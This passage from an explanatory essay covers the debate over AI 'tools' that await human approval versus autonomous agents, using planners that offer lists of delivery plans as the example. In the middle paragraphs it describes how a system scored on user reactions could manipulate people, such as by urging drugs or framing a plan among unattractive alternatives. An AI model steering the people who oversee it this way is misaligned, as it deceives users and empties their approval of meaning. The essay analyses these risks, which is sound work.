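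He also doubts that people could judge the plans of a very capable system. A chess program's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody may be able to verify by hand how the protein will fold. Longer lists don't solve this. A person who can't tell good plans from bad ones still exerts log₂ k bits of selection, but the result is no better than a random pick. The objection is much weaker for delivery schedules, where the dispatcher can follow each step and phone the driver.

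Yudkowsky warns most seriously about systems that choose what to tell the user. If the system's score depends on how the user will react, it may find explanations that produce the desired reaction for the wrong reason. For instance, a system scored on how happy the user is with the result might try to persuade them to take drugs.

Ordinary top-k and top-quality planners don't model their readers, so they can't do this. A diverse planner could come closer if its developers trained it to produce lists that people accept. It would then learn to favour plans that look good, including those that people overrate. It might also learn to surround one plan with unattractive alternatives, as in the example of agenda control, even if nobody programmed it to steer the user.

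Yudkowsky says he hasn't worked out exactly what is gained when a person approves a machine's suggestion. The answer depends partly on how the machine made the list. If the k plans on it come from a trusted distribution, even a poor judge can increase the probability of harm by at most a factor of k. With a complete top-quality set, the person can apply any preference among the plans within the quality bound, but has to reject the harmful ones. The person also has to reject harmful plans from a top-k list, which may omit the plan they would have liked best.

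The dispute was also about whether people would keep using tools if agents were available. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software doesn't ask for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix by itself, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them. Commenters on Karnofsky's argument added that a tool is easy to turn into an agent. The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would also learn better than tools, because they can choose which actions to try and which data to collect. Karnofsky had accepted that some people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but thought this called for measures to stop them. He also expected people to remove human checks gradually, after the steps being checked had proved reliable.

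By 2026, the boundary between tools that wait for a person's decision and agents that nobody supervises was less clear than either side's examples suggest. The developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed stay involved from planning to execution, so what they use fits neither category.

Time pressure affects the three kinds of list differently. A complete set takes the longest to compute and often the longest to read, so people in a hurry are likely to give it up first. A diverse list helps only if they compare its plans. A list that starts with the lowest-cost plan is the easiest to use without thinking, because the planner has already ranked the plans. If the dispatcher accepts the first plan every day without reading the others, a top-k planner gives the same results as an agent that automatically carries out the lowest-cost plan.
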